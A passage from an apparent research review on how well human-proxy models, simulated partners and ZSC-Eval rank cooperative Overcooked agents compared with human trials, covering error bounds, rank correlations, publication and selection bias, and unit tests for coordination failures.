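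The next closest matches were two kinds of car that accelerated at random, with crash rates of 91% and 98%. Three rule-based drivers that almost never crashed matched worst. Good driving depends on braking at the right moment, but comparing how often each speed or acceleration occurs doesn't test timing. Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted the simulated drivers as training partners, but a driver that crashes this often would also make a poor test partner.

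Carroll and colleagues checked their models on games between people and agents, the more relevant test. What the cloned models had learned from human pairs was still useful with an AI partner, since they predicted people's actions in these games much better than the self-play and population-trained agents did. But the researchers averaged the results over games with all the agents, which can hide a large error that occurs with only one of them.

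They also warned that reinforcement learning will exploit a cloned human model's errors in unfamiliar situations. One remedy they suggest is to periodically record people playing with the current agent and retrain the human model on those games. This follows DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method by Ross and colleagues in which the imitator acts, the expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the imitator learns from the enlarged dataset. New recordings can correct the human model for agents that people have already played with, but the next agent may again do something new.

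### When the ranking is safe

Whether a proxy ranks agents correctly depends on how its errors differ between them. Write d(A) for agent A's gap to people, J(A, P) − J(A, people). For two agents A and B:

J(A, P) − J(B, P) = [J(A, people) − J(B, people)] + d(A) − d(B)

If a slow proxy costs every agent 50 points, d(A) and d(B) are equal and cancel out.

Usually we don't know that the errors are equal. Suppose we know only that no agent's error is larger than D in either direction. In the worst case, the proxy's score is D too low for one agent and D too high for the other, which changes the difference between them by 2D. The proxy is sure to rank the two agents correctly if their proxy scores differ by more than 2D. With the 66-point limit for e = 0.001, one agent would have to lead by more than 132 points on a 200-point scale. With a limit of 10 points, a lead of more than 20 is enough.

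The proxy can rank two agents correctly even when its error on each is much larger than the gap between their scores. If we knew that it underrates every agent by 50 to 60 points, an agent that leads by more than 10 points with the proxy would also score higher with real people. The ranking can be wrong when the error varies more between agents, and the error for an agent with unusual habits is likely to differ from the rest.

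An invented example shows how this can reverse the ranking of two agents. Agent A is fast and scores 200 with any partner in 70% of its games, but in the other 30% it blocks a corridor. The proxy then freezes and the team scores 0, while a person steps aside and the team scores 180. Agent B never blocks the corridor and always scores 150. A therefore averages 140 with the proxy and 194 with people, so it ranks below B in the proxy test and above B in the human test.

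| Pair | Corridor clear (70% of A's games) | Corridor blocked (30% of A's games) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with the proxy | 200 | 0 | 140 |
| A with people | 200 | 180 | 194 |
| B with either | 150 | Never happens | 150 |

B scores 10 points higher than A with the proxy, but A scores 44 points higher than B with people. The proxy's score is exactly right for B and 54 points too low for A. This error is within the bound, which allows up to 60 points when 30% of games diverge. A difference of about 0.0009 per timestep is enough to make 30% of games diverge over 400 timesteps.

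In the Coordination Ring layout, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents also kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The cloned human proxies would not stay stuck forever, because a hand-written rule makes them move at random when blocked, but a random step is different from a decision to let the agent pass. In a blocked corridor, an agent's score could depend more on this rule than on anything the proxy learned from people. Without such randomness, one mismatch can ruin the rest of an episode, as it did in the 2019 planning experiments, where play got stuck in loops.

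Simulated traffic also causes larger scoring errors for some driving programs than for others. *CaRL* (2025) compares planners, the programs that choose a car's route and speed, on the nuPlan benchmark. In one version, the other cars repeat their recorded movements and don't react. In another, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Diffusion Planner scores 90 with the recorded traffic and 83 with the reactive cars, while CaRL's own planner scores 91.3 and 90.6. CaRL's lead is therefore about 1 point with recorded traffic and almost 8 with reactive cars.

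*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces simulated drivers controlled by a formula with ones that learned from data. Planners based on hand-written rules then score lower, perhaps because the simple behavior of the original traffic had helped them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that when Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) made a similar change for many planners, the scores fell by different amounts and the ranking changed. The 2026 paper attributes part of such shifts to the scoring rules, some of which penalize a planner for leaving the path that the recorded human took. None of these comparisons includes live human drivers, so they show that the choice of simulated partner affects the results, but not how the planners would rank with people.

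### What held-out accuracy can certify

Researchers often check a proxy by measuring its accuracy on recorded games that they didn't use to fit it. Accuracy is the share of timesteps at which the proxy's most probable action is the one the person took. It is easy to measure and compare, but it is a poor measure of e. If a person goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, a perfect model of that person and a model that always goes left both have an accuracy of 60%, although the second model's total variation distance from the person is 0.4. High accuracy figures for a proxy, including those for Hanabi, therefore don't guarantee accurate scores.

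The prediction loss is more informative because it takes the probabilities into account. Part of the loss comes from the person's own unpredictability, which no model can remove. The rest is the excess loss, and the average distance e is at most the square root of half of it. An excess of 0.1, about the difference in loss between some of the cloned cooks that Yang and colleagues compared, allows a distance of up to 0.22 per timestep. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.001, the excess would have to be no more than 0.000002. Researchers can't calculate the excess directly because they don't know how unpredictable the person is.

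The held-out recordings are also too few to confirm that a proxy meets the standard for a 10-point guarantee. Carroll and colleagues had only about 2,700 examples per layout for checking the test proxy. Even if we could recognize every mismatch, a proxy that met the standard would produce on average only one mismatch for every three samples of that size. A proxy several times worse could easily produce none in a single sample.

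Held-out accuracy can still reveal that a proxy predicts people poorly in common situations, and it can help researchers choose between two proxies fitted to the same recordings. If the held-out games show people playing with the tested agent, it also gives direct evidence of how well the proxy predicts people's reactions to that agent. If the recordings are of human pairs, good predictions show only that the proxy acts much like those people in the situations that often arise between them. An agent that plays like a person will mostly stay in those situations, so its proxy score is more trustworthy than that of an agent with strange habits. But strange habits are one of the main things the test is meant to detect. A designer who keeps the agent with the highest proxy score may also be choosing it partly because the proxy's errors raised its score.

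## Do proxy scores rank agents in the same order as people do?

A designer who picks agents by proxy score needs to know whether tests with people would have led to the same choice. To find out, the designer can score the same agents with the proxy and with people, then compare the two rankings. Wang and colleagues did this for five agents in two Overcooked kitchens. The proxy came close to the human order in one kitchen but reversed the order of the three best agents in the other. Several teams that introduced a new agent also tested it both ways, and it came first with both the proxy and people. Those results are encouraging, but agreement on first place is much easier to get than agreement on the whole order.

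### Test partners made from preferences

Wang and colleagues wanted to replace the human proxy. Their toolkit, ZSC-Eval, uses no recordings of people. It assumes that a reward function can describe a partner's habits, so that someone who hates fetching dishes acts like a program that loses points whenever it picks one up. Each simulated partner therefore gets its own reward:

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

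Here r is the team's ordinary reward for soup. φ_j is 1 if event j, such as the partner picking up a dish, happens at that timestep, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is the number of points the partner gains or loses for the event. Taking an onion from the dispenser can have a weight of −20, 0 or 10, and standing still can have a weight of −0.1, 0 or 0.1. At most three weights can differ from zero, which excludes very odd partners. The soup reward stays in the formula so that a partner with strong preferences still has an incentive to cook.

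Two programs then learn together by trial and error. The one with the modified reward becomes a candidate test partner, and the other earns only the soup reward and becomes an approximate best response to that partner. The researchers generated up to 194 candidates this way and discarded any that couldn't deliver a soup even when paired with its own best response.

Many of the remaining candidates work best with the same kind of agent. For example, a partner that avoids dishes and one that favors onions may both work best with an agent that takes care of the dishes, so testing with both adds little. ZSC-Eval therefore selects partners by how much their best responses differ, not by how much the partners themselves differ. It counts how often each event happens in the best response's games, which gives a list of numbers θ for each candidate. The similarity of candidates i and j is θᵢ · θⱼ,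 the sum of the products of matching entries.

The program then searches for a group whose table of similarities has a large determinant. The determinant is close to zero if some of the best responses are near copies of each other. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity s, it is 1 − s². This is 0.19 if s is 0.9 and 0.99 if s is 0.1, so the second pair scores higher. The final set has up to 30 partners per layout and includes half-trained versions of some of them, to cover less skilled players.

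ZSC-Eval also changes how agents are scored. A raw return depends heavily on how good the partner is, so Wang and colleagues divide it by what the best response achieves with the same partner:

BR-Prox(A, P) = J(A, P) / J(BR(P), P)

BR-Prox (best-response proximity) divides an agent's score with a partner by the score of the best response to that partner. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a clumsy partner, where the best response scores 80, and 120 with a skilled partner, where the best response scores 200. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.60, so the agent came closer to what was possible with the clumsy partner, even though its raw score was twice as high with the skilled one. An agent's overall result is the average of the middle half of its ratios, which keeps a few extreme partners from dominating.

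The best response plays the same role here as the gold-standard agent in the 2019 experiments, since both trained with the partner used in the test. One minus the ratio is the gap to the exact model as a share of the best response's score. Neither the ratio nor the gap includes scores with people. A high BR-Prox shows that an agent copes with many invented partners, but only a human trial can show whether those partners are a good substitute for people.

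### Five agents in two kitchens

For their human trial, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people aged 18 to 35 through a university and kept data from 145. About half had played the commercial version of Overcooked. Each person played one 400-timestep round with each of seven agents on each of two layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The agents and layouts came in random order.

The comparison of rankings covers five of the seven agents. One is a plain self-play agent. The other four learned with a pool of training partners:

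- Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) uses self-play agents saved at different stages of their training.
- Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) also rewards the members of the pool for acting differently from each other.
- Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) adds partners with unusual preferences.
- Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE) enlarges its pool over many generations, with each new agent meant to fix cases where the existing ones cooperate badly.

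The researchers ranked the agents from 1 (best) to 5 with people and with three kinds of simulated partner:

| Layout | Test partner | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval partners | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Coordination Ring | Human proxy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
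| Coordination Ring | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Counter Circuit | Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Counter Circuit | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 if two tests order the agents identically and −1 if they order them in reverse:

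ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

In this formula, n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. In Counter Circuit, the human proxy swaps HSP and MEP, which rank first and third with people, so each has a difference of 2. The other three agents have the same rank in both tests. The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60. In Coordination Ring, the proxy swaps only HSP and FCP, which have adjacent ranks, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.90.

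The correlation of 0.60 in Counter Circuit comes entirely from the two weakest agents, COLE and self-play, which the proxy correctly ranked fourth and last. The proxy reversed the human order of the top three, a correlation of −1. A designer using it to choose an agent would have picked MEP, which came third with people. The ranks don't show how many points that choice would have lost. In Coordination Ring, the proxy's top agent was also the best with people.

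Five agents are also too few to prove much. Of their 120 possible orders, one matches the human order exactly, and four others swap a single pair of neighbors, which gives a rank correlation of 0.90. A test that ordered the agents at random would therefore score at least 0.90 in 5 of 120 cases (about 4%) and at least 0.60 in 21 of 120 (17.5%).

Even these odds make the tests look harder than they are. Researchers have known since the 2019 experiments that self-play agents tend to do badly with unfamiliar partners, and nobody needs a new proxy to put one last. With self-play fixed in last place, only 24 orders remain for the other four agents, and chance does much better:

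| Correlation of at least | Any order of five agents | Self-play already known to be last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| 0.90 | 5 of 120 (4%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| 0.60 | 21 of 120 (18%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

So the result in Counter Circuit is about what one could expect from knowing that self-play is worst and guessing the rest.

The same table also lets us compare the proxy with reusing the human ranking from the other kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the proxy ranked the agents in the same order as people did in Coordination Ring, so a designer who skipped the proxy and reused that human ranking would also have reached 0.60. In Coordination Ring, the proxy's 0.90 was higher than the human ranking from Counter Circuit would have achieved.

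People's ranking of the agents also depends on the kitchen, so a proxy has no single order to match. HSP moved from third place to first between the two kitchens, and MEP moved the other way. A proxy that ranks agents accurately in one kitchen may rank them badly in the next, even if the recordings it learned from are just as good.

In both layouts, the proxy's ranking was closer to people's than the ranking from self-play test partners. Scores with self-play partners put COLE second in one layout and first in the other, although it ranked fourth with people, and put HSP fourth in both. This slightly supports fitting a test partner to people. Cases like these, where two kinds of simulated partner disagree and the results with people are closer to one of them, are more informative than cases where every test gives the same answer.

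### How strong is the case for ZSC-Eval?

The ZSC-Eval partners matched the human order at least as well as the proxy did, with correlations of 0.90 and 1.00. They ranked the agents in the same order as the proxy in Coordination Ring, so their advantage comes entirely from the order of three agents in Counter Circuit. If we assume that self-play comes last, even a random ordering of the other agents would match the human order perfectly one time in 24.

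Wang and colleagues were also evaluating their own method. They chose the events that define the partners, the rule for selecting partners and the way of scoring agents. They acknowledge that the events need careful design by hand and may not cover everything that real partners do. Tests of ZSC-Eval by an independent team, in new layouts, would provide stronger evidence.

Testing with ZSC-Eval partners may give HSP an advantage, because HSP trains with similar partners, whose preferences also come from event-based rewards. In a wider benchmark with ZSC-Eval partners, covering nine layouts and three sizes of training pool, HSP came first in 13 of 27 rankings, and some of that success may reflect familiarity with this type of partner. The human trial gives little sign of a large bias, though the evidence comes from only two layouts, too few to be conclusive. HSP also ranked first with people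 in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, it ranked only one place higher with ZSC-Eval partners than with people, as it did with the proxy.

Ranks also treat a lead of 1 point the same as a lead of 50. If FCP was only slightly ahead of HSP with people in Coordination Ring, another group of 145 participants might have put HSP ahead. The proxy's correlation there would have been 1.00 instead of 0.90, with no change in the proxy. Readers need the scores and their margins of error to tell whether the proxy's ranking was wrong or the two agents were nearly tied with people.

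Testing more agents would help too. A random order of ten agents reaches a correlation of about 0.56 only one time in 20, so 0.60 would be real evidence that the proxy ranks agents as people do. The comparison leaves out two agents that participants in this trial played with, TrajeDi and E3T. Including them would have raised the number of possible orders from 120 to 5,040.

Rank correlation also depends on the choice of kitchen layouts. Wang and colleagues found that the agents in their benchmark scored nearly the same in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play did well. When agents are nearly tied, small random differences decide their order, so a proxy could get a low rank correlation in those layouts even if it imitates people well. A low correlation would also matter less there, because the designer would lose little by choosing the wrong agent.

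### New agents that came first in both tests

Most of the other evidence comes from papers that introduce a training method and compare it with other methods. An influential early example is Fictitious Co-Play, for which Strouse and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and saved each one at three stages: untrained, about half as good as its final version, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 of these fixed partners. The fully trained partners had settled on different conventions, and the earlier versions stood in for less skilled players.

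The researchers recorded five games in each of five layouts and built the human proxy from half of the data. FCP scored higher with this proxy than a self-play agent, a population-trained agent and an agent trained with a model cloned from human play. Then 114 people played 20 one-minute episodes each, and FCP again scored higher than all three (p < .001). The agent trained with the cloned model scored higher than the self-play agent in both tests.

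The human trial did not show a clear difference between the agent trained with a cloned human and the population-trained agent. FCP's lead had a test statistic of 7.8 over the first and 8.2 over the second, which suggests that the two were only about 0.4 standard errors apart. The trial could hardly have shown a proxy to be wrong, whichever of the two it ranked higher.

FCP scored highest overall with both the proxy and people, but its lead was less consistent across kitchen layouts with people. It beat every rival in every layout with the proxy, but only tied for best in some layouts with people. The winning agent in the 2019 user study also had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy.

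Wang and colleagues list the test partners used in ten lines of earlier Overcooked research. Eight of the ten used both proxies and people. Among them are PECAN (2023), which tries to recognize what kind of partner it has and adapts to it, and COLE (2023), whose developers used proxies and other trained agents in one paper and people in a follow-up.

Some of COLE's developers also worked on ZSC-Eval, which tested COLE again alongside methods from other teams. In both of the kitchens that Wang and colleagues used, COLE ranked fourth of five with the proxy and fourth with people, so here the proxy correctly placed an agent that did not win. But their version of COLE may have been weaker than the original, because they replaced one of its calculations with a simpler ranking to save time.

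*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more recent method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), which creates varied training partners by taking away reward when they come close to certain situations. The program picks these situations from earlier play, and each partner has to find a way around them. If the usual route around the kitchen is penalized, for example, a partner may learn to go the other way. The program gradually avoids penalizing situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate. The agent that researchers later test trains without these penalties, alongside these partners and copies of itself.

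Forty people played with SBC and six other agents in all five standard layouts, for 35 one-minute episodes each. SBC scored highest in every layout, both with people and with the proxy.

Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP), by Zhang and colleagues, varies both the kitchens and the partners used in training. The researchers trained self-play agents in many computer-generated kitchens and saved copies of each at an early, middle and late stage. They then trained the final agent with these copies in equally varied kitchens. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some anticipation of its partner's actions. The final agent had not trained in any of the five standard layouts, while most of the agents it was compared with had trained separately in each one.

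CECP had the highest average score with both the proxies and people, but the two tests did not cover the same kitchens. The main proxy result is an average over five kitchens, while the 73 participants were divided between two, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, with roughly 36 in each. Each test proxy for these two kitchens was trained on only five recorded games.

| Study | Layouts with people | Agents compared | People | Result with the proxy | Result with people | Did the order hold? |
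|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Coordination Ring | 5 | 145 | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, self-play | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play | Same winner, one pair swapped |
| Wang and colleagues | Counter Circuit | 5 | The same 145 | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play | Different winner, top three reversed |
| Strouse and colleagues | Five | 4 | 114 | FCP first with 10.6 deliveries in 540 timesteps | FCP first in episodes of 300 timesteps | Same winner, two rivals too close to rank with people |
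| Kang and colleagues | Five | 7 | 40 | SBC first in every layout | SBC first in every layout | Same winner, no rank correlation reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two | 6 | 73 | CECP has the highest average over five layouts | CECP has the highest average over two layouts | Same winner, no rank correlation reported |

### First place, full order and score level

An agent that is far ahead of the others can rank first with almost any test partner, even one nothing like a person, because a large enough lead outweighs the proxy's errors.

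In experiments by Strouse and colleagues, FCP came first with the human proxy, with a varied set of self-play agents, and with untrained partners that acted at random. All three tests predicted the winner of the human trial, even though the random partners didn't model how people cook. Likewise, SBC and CECP had the highest average scores in cross-play, where no partner had learned from people. These results support using a proxy to spot a large improvement, but they don't show that the proxy needed to be humanlike.

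Two tests can rank the same agent first and still put most of the others in a different order. Kang and colleagues report cross-play returns for each layout, which can be averaged, and delivery counts from games with people for six of their agents. GAMMA, one of the rivals, trains with partners sampled from a learned model of playing styles. E3T trains with a partner that mixes E3T's own behavior with random actions.

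| Agent | Average cross-play return | Deliveries per episode with people |
|---|---|---|
| SBC | 279 | 2.9 |
| FCP | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

SBC ranks first both in cross-play and with people, yet the rank correlation between the two is only about 0.03. E3T and MEP are at the bottom in cross-play but second and third with people. Cross-play scores would have correctly identified the best agent, but they would have badly misled a designer choosing among the other five.

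This comparison is rough. In cross-play, each agent plays with partners made by its own training method, so the agents don't face the same test. Asymmetric Advantages, where some returns are close to 500, also strongly affects the averages. Without it, the cross-play column correlates at about 0.46 with the same delivery counts. Kang and colleagues also don't specify whether the counts include deliveries made by the person. The comparison doesn't directly test their human proxy, but it shows why agreement on the best agent is poor evidence that the rest of a ranking is right.

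The studies provide even less evidence about score levels. Strouse and colleagues used longer episodes with the proxy than with people, and dividing the scores by episode length doesn't make them comparable, because the slow start before the first soup takes up a larger share of a short episode. Zhang and colleagues report averages over different sets of layouts, and Wang and colleagues compare ranks.

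Of these four studies, Kang and colleagues' comes closest to comparing how high agents score with the proxy and with people. They divide both scores by the return of a self-play pair in the same layout. The resulting ratios could show whether the proxy overstates how well agents do with people, but the researchers use them to compare agents with each other. None of the studies gives a way to convert a proxy score, such as 160, into a score with people.

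### Are the published successes a selected sample?

Published results can make proxies look more reliable than they are, because a paper that presents a new agent is more convincing if the agent wins with people as well as with the proxy. Suppose 100 teams each develop an agent. Half of the agents beat their rivals with the proxy and half beat them with people, but the proxy is useless, so the two results are unrelated. Then 25 agents win both tests, 50 win only one, and 25 win neither. If only the teams with two wins publish, readers will find 25 papers in which the proxy agreed with people and none in which it didn't, even though the tests disagreed for half of the agents.

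Real publishing is less extreme, and there is no sign that any of these teams hid a failed trial. The agreement in the published papers may well be genuine. But we can't tell from these papers how often a proxy favored an agent that people then found no better than its rivals, because teams have less reason to write up that result.

A study can also use a proxy to select an agent's design before people play with it. Strouse and colleagues tried pools built from 4 to 128 self-play agents and scored the resulting FCP agents with the human proxy. The score rose from 8.4 deliveries with 4 self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, then stayed about the same, so they chose 32.

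A version of FCP whose training partners had different network designs made 9.9 deliveries with the proxy, against 10.6 for standard FCP, a difference too small to be sure of. The human trials instead compared standard FCP with a version trained without the earlier stages of its partners, which had made only 4.7 deliveries with the proxy. The results with people confirmed that large difference (p < .001). Testing only the most important versions with people is sensible, but it leaves out the small differences, where a proxy is most likely to be wrong.

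Unequal tuning can also make proxy and human rankings agree. Kang and colleagues used simulated test results to tune SBC's two main settings separately for each layout, but kept one set of method-specific settings for each competing method across all layouts. Better tuning may help an agent cook with any partner. If so, the extra tuning would raise SBC's scores with both the proxy and people, and their agreement would show little about whether the proxy can compare equally well-tuned agents.

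The successes are also not fully independent. Kang et al. and Zhang et al. both fitted their proxies to the recordings that Carroll et al. released in 2019. If the players in those recordings happened to represent the people in later trials well, both studies benefited, and a proxy fitted to other recordings might do worse.

Wang and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because they were offering an alternative to the human proxy and a kitchen in which the proxy failed helped their case. Theirs is the only one of the four studies in which a different agent scored best with the proxy than with people. Their two kitchens may not be typical, but the three new methods that won with both the proxy and people don't show that proxies always pick the right agent either.

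A fairer estimate would need a list of agents fixed before any testing, including mediocre ones and pairs that the proxy can barely separate. Until someone runs such a trial, researchers could use the eight lines of research that tested agents with both proxies and people, computing a rank correlation within each study and combining the results. This would cover far more than five agents. Unpublished studies would still be missing, so the combined figure would probably be too favorable to the proxies.

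## High proxy scores that do not show coordination with people

A human proxy is a fixed program, so an agent that practices with it can learn any habit that earns reward, whether or not the habit works with people. For example, the cloned cooks from 2019 move at random when they get stuck, so an agent could learn to stand still in a narrow passage until the cook steps out of the way. A person might instead wait for the agent to move first, in which case the agent would get in the person's way despite scoring well with the proxy.

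### Agents trained with a human clone

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to make agents less dependent on any one partner. Their method, GAMMA, uses a generative model of playing styles. One part of the model compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player acts. The other predicts the player's next action from these numbers and the game so far. Drawing new numbers at random produces a new partner, so the agent can practice with a different one in every episode.

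The recordings can come from programs, people or both. A version called GAMMA HA (human-adaptive) first learns from games between programs. The researchers then adjust the model with a small number of human recordings and draw partners whose styles are close to the recorded people's.

Liang and colleagues used a cloned cook, fitted to held-out human recordings, to score agents that had trained only with simulated partners. They did not use this test for BC-trained agents, which practice with a human clone, because they thought such agents could easily exploit it and a high score would not indicate how well they do with people. Earlier studies, including the 2019 experiments, had scored BC-trained agents with a human clone.

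The researchers did run the comparison and put it in an appendix. With the held-out clone, GAMMA HA learned faster than the BC-trained agent in Counter Circuit but ended up no better. They then had 80 people play one-minute games with nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version of it called Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder version, the cooks can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. These are the average scores with people:

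| Agent | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 | 34 |
| FCP with GAMMA | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 27 |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | 72 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 64 |
| MEP with GAMMA | 81 | 88 |
| BC-trained | 54 | 85 |
| BC-trained with GAMMA | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA HA | 91 | 93 |

CoMeDi trains an agent with a pool of partners chosen to have incompatible conventions. "With GAMMA" means that the agent practiced with partners from a generative model of the same pool or of human recordings.

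In Counter Circuit, GAMMA HA scored 37 points more than the BC-trained agent when paired with people, but had no such advantage when paired with the clone. We would expect this if the BC-trained agent had learned to exploit cloned cooks. Alternatively, the clone may have been too weak a partner for GAMMA HA's advantage to show, since cloned cooks played Counter Circuit poorly in 2019.

In Multi-strategy Counter, the BC-trained agent scored 21 points more than MEP with people, but the difference was not significant (p = .43). Practicing with a human clone therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent bad with people, but it does make the agent's score with another clone hard to interpret. Leaving that score out is reasonable, but then no cheap test covers all nine agents.

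Liang and colleagues report that GAMMA HA beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% and 43% in the two kitchens. But their table of scores shows a lead of about 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the BC-trained agent in Multi-strategy Counter.

### Searching for difficult partners

Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, used the same kind of generative model to look for partners with whom the agent does badly. A search for the lowest score would mostly find partners that nobody could work with. When the researchers tried this, one of the partners it found simply stood in a corner. Their method, GOAT, looks for high regret instead:

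Regret(P, A) = J(P, P) − J(P, A)

Here P is the simulated partner and A is the agent in training. A partner that earns nothing even with its own copy has a regret of zero. One that scores 200 with its copy but 40 with the agent has a regret of 160, which suggests that the agent has something to learn. The search can change only the numbers that describe the partner's style, not the generative model, so it can't train partners to sabotage the game.

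GOAT's generative model learned from games between MEP agents, so GOAT never practiced with a clone of a person. This makes testing it with such a clone fairer, and the researchers again excluded the BC-trained agent from the test. GOAT scored significantly higher with the clone than four other agents did in both Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter.

A trial with 40 people confirmed only part of this result. GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = .35) or MEP (p = 1.0), although it had a clear lead in tests with the clone.

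Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three agents were close to the best possible score there. They may be right, but in the 2024 trial GAMMA HA scored 10 points more than MEP with GAMMA in this kitchen, so there was probably some room for improvement. A group of 40 people may also be too small to detect a modest lead. The reported p-values don't settle this, because the tests probably treated many observations from the same game as independent. One p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 people playing a few games each could hardly produce.

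### What a split dataset leaves in common

Splitting the recordings between the training model and the test proxy partly protects against exploitation. If a few players in the training model's half always go clockwise, an agent may learn to rely on that, and its score will drop with a proxy that learned from players who don't.

As in 2019, however, the two models usually share a pool of players, the kitchens, the inputs and the learning method, and splitting the data can't reveal errors that come from what they share. The same person can even appear in both halves unless researchers keep each person's games in the same half. If the inputs describe the current state of the kitchen but not how long the partner has been waiting, neither model can reproduce a person's growing impatience, so neither training nor testing will show how that impatience affects an agent that keeps its partner waiting.

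In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) provide an example of how agents can score higher when their training and test partners are built by the same methods. They scored agents with 20 test partners. Ten were clones fitted to held-out recordings, and ten were hand-built planners that choose a task and a route but have adjustable human flaws, such as pausing or taking a wrong step. An agent trained with a mixture of clones and planners earned significantly more reward with these partners than one trained with clones alone.

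The individual test partners were new to both agents, but the mixture of partners was the same as in the first agent's training. The researchers think this is the most likely reason for the first agent's lead, which came entirely from one of the four kitchens. When they checked how sensibly the agents behaved in difficult situations, the two were about equal.

A stricter split would keep each player's data on only one side and use different inputs or a different learning method for the test proxy. Researchers can also compare only agents that have never trained with a human model, as Zhang and colleagues did. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their Hanabi proxies behind an interface so that designers can't train agents on them.

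### The best of many candidates

An agent can also end up fitted to a proxy that it never trained with, because the designer uses the proxy to choose among many versions. Suppose ten agents would all score 100 with people, and the proxy's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten proxy scores will on average be about 115, or 1.54 standard deviations too high. The designer who picks the agent with that score gets one that is no better with people than the other nine.

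The overstatement grows with the number of agents, though more and more slowly:

| Equally good agents compared | Average overstatement of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 20 | 19 points |
| 100 | 25 points |

Running more episodes reduces only the error that comes from chance in individual games. If an agent's route around the counter happens to suit the proxy better than it suits people, its score will still be too high after a million episodes. To detect this, the designer has to test the selected agent with partners that were not used to select it, preferably people.

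Errors shared by all the agents do less harm because they cancel out when the agents are compared. If the agents' errors have correlation c, the winner's advantage from luck is multiplied by √(1 − c). With a correlation of 0.75, the 15-point advantage falls to about 8 points.

Choosing by proxy score can still be worthwhile when the agents' true scores differ. Suppose those scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of ten agents will then lead the average agent by about 22 points on the proxy, and on average half of that lead reflects a difference in true scores. Choosing this agent therefore gains the designer about 11 points, and reporting 22 would overstate the gain.

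The same effect can arise when researchers train an agent several times and pair people only with the run that has the highest proxy score. Liang et al. and Chaudhary et al. avoided this by training each agent five times and picking one of those runs at random for each game with a person. Their scores with people therefore reflect a method's typical performance.

Selecting a human model by its performance can also yield one that is less typical of people. When Knott and colleagues trained an agent with a single clone, they used the best-performing of 20. That clone was probably a better cook than most of the others, so the agent got less practice with weak partners.

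### Failures that an average hides

Suppose an agent scores 200 in most games but stops working whenever its partner leaves a plate on the counter. If that happens early in 2% of games and those games score zero, the average falls by only 4 points, which a designer could easily mistake for noise. But with thousands of users, the failure would happen every day.

Knott and colleagues looked for such failures with unit tests, an idea from software engineering. A programmer writes down a situation that might cause trouble, together with the correct result, and checks whether the program produces it. The researchers did the same for Overcooked. They used only situations in which the right behavior is obvious, and they varied details such as the cooks' starting positions. For each test, they ran 50 attempts and counted the successes. Some examples:

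| What the test checks | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual states | A finished soup is standing on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Unusual states | The agent is holding an object it doesn't need | Put it down |
| Different partners | The agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup | Move out of the way |
| Different partners | Both cooks hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
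| Different partners, with memory | The partner has stopped playing | Take over the partner's tasks |

None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. To check that the tests were passable, the researchers gave them to one of their hand-built planners with its human flaws removed. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those with different partners and 75% of those meant to require memory. The planner doesn't remember what its partner did earlier, so the 75% suggests that an agent can pass many of the memory tests without memory.

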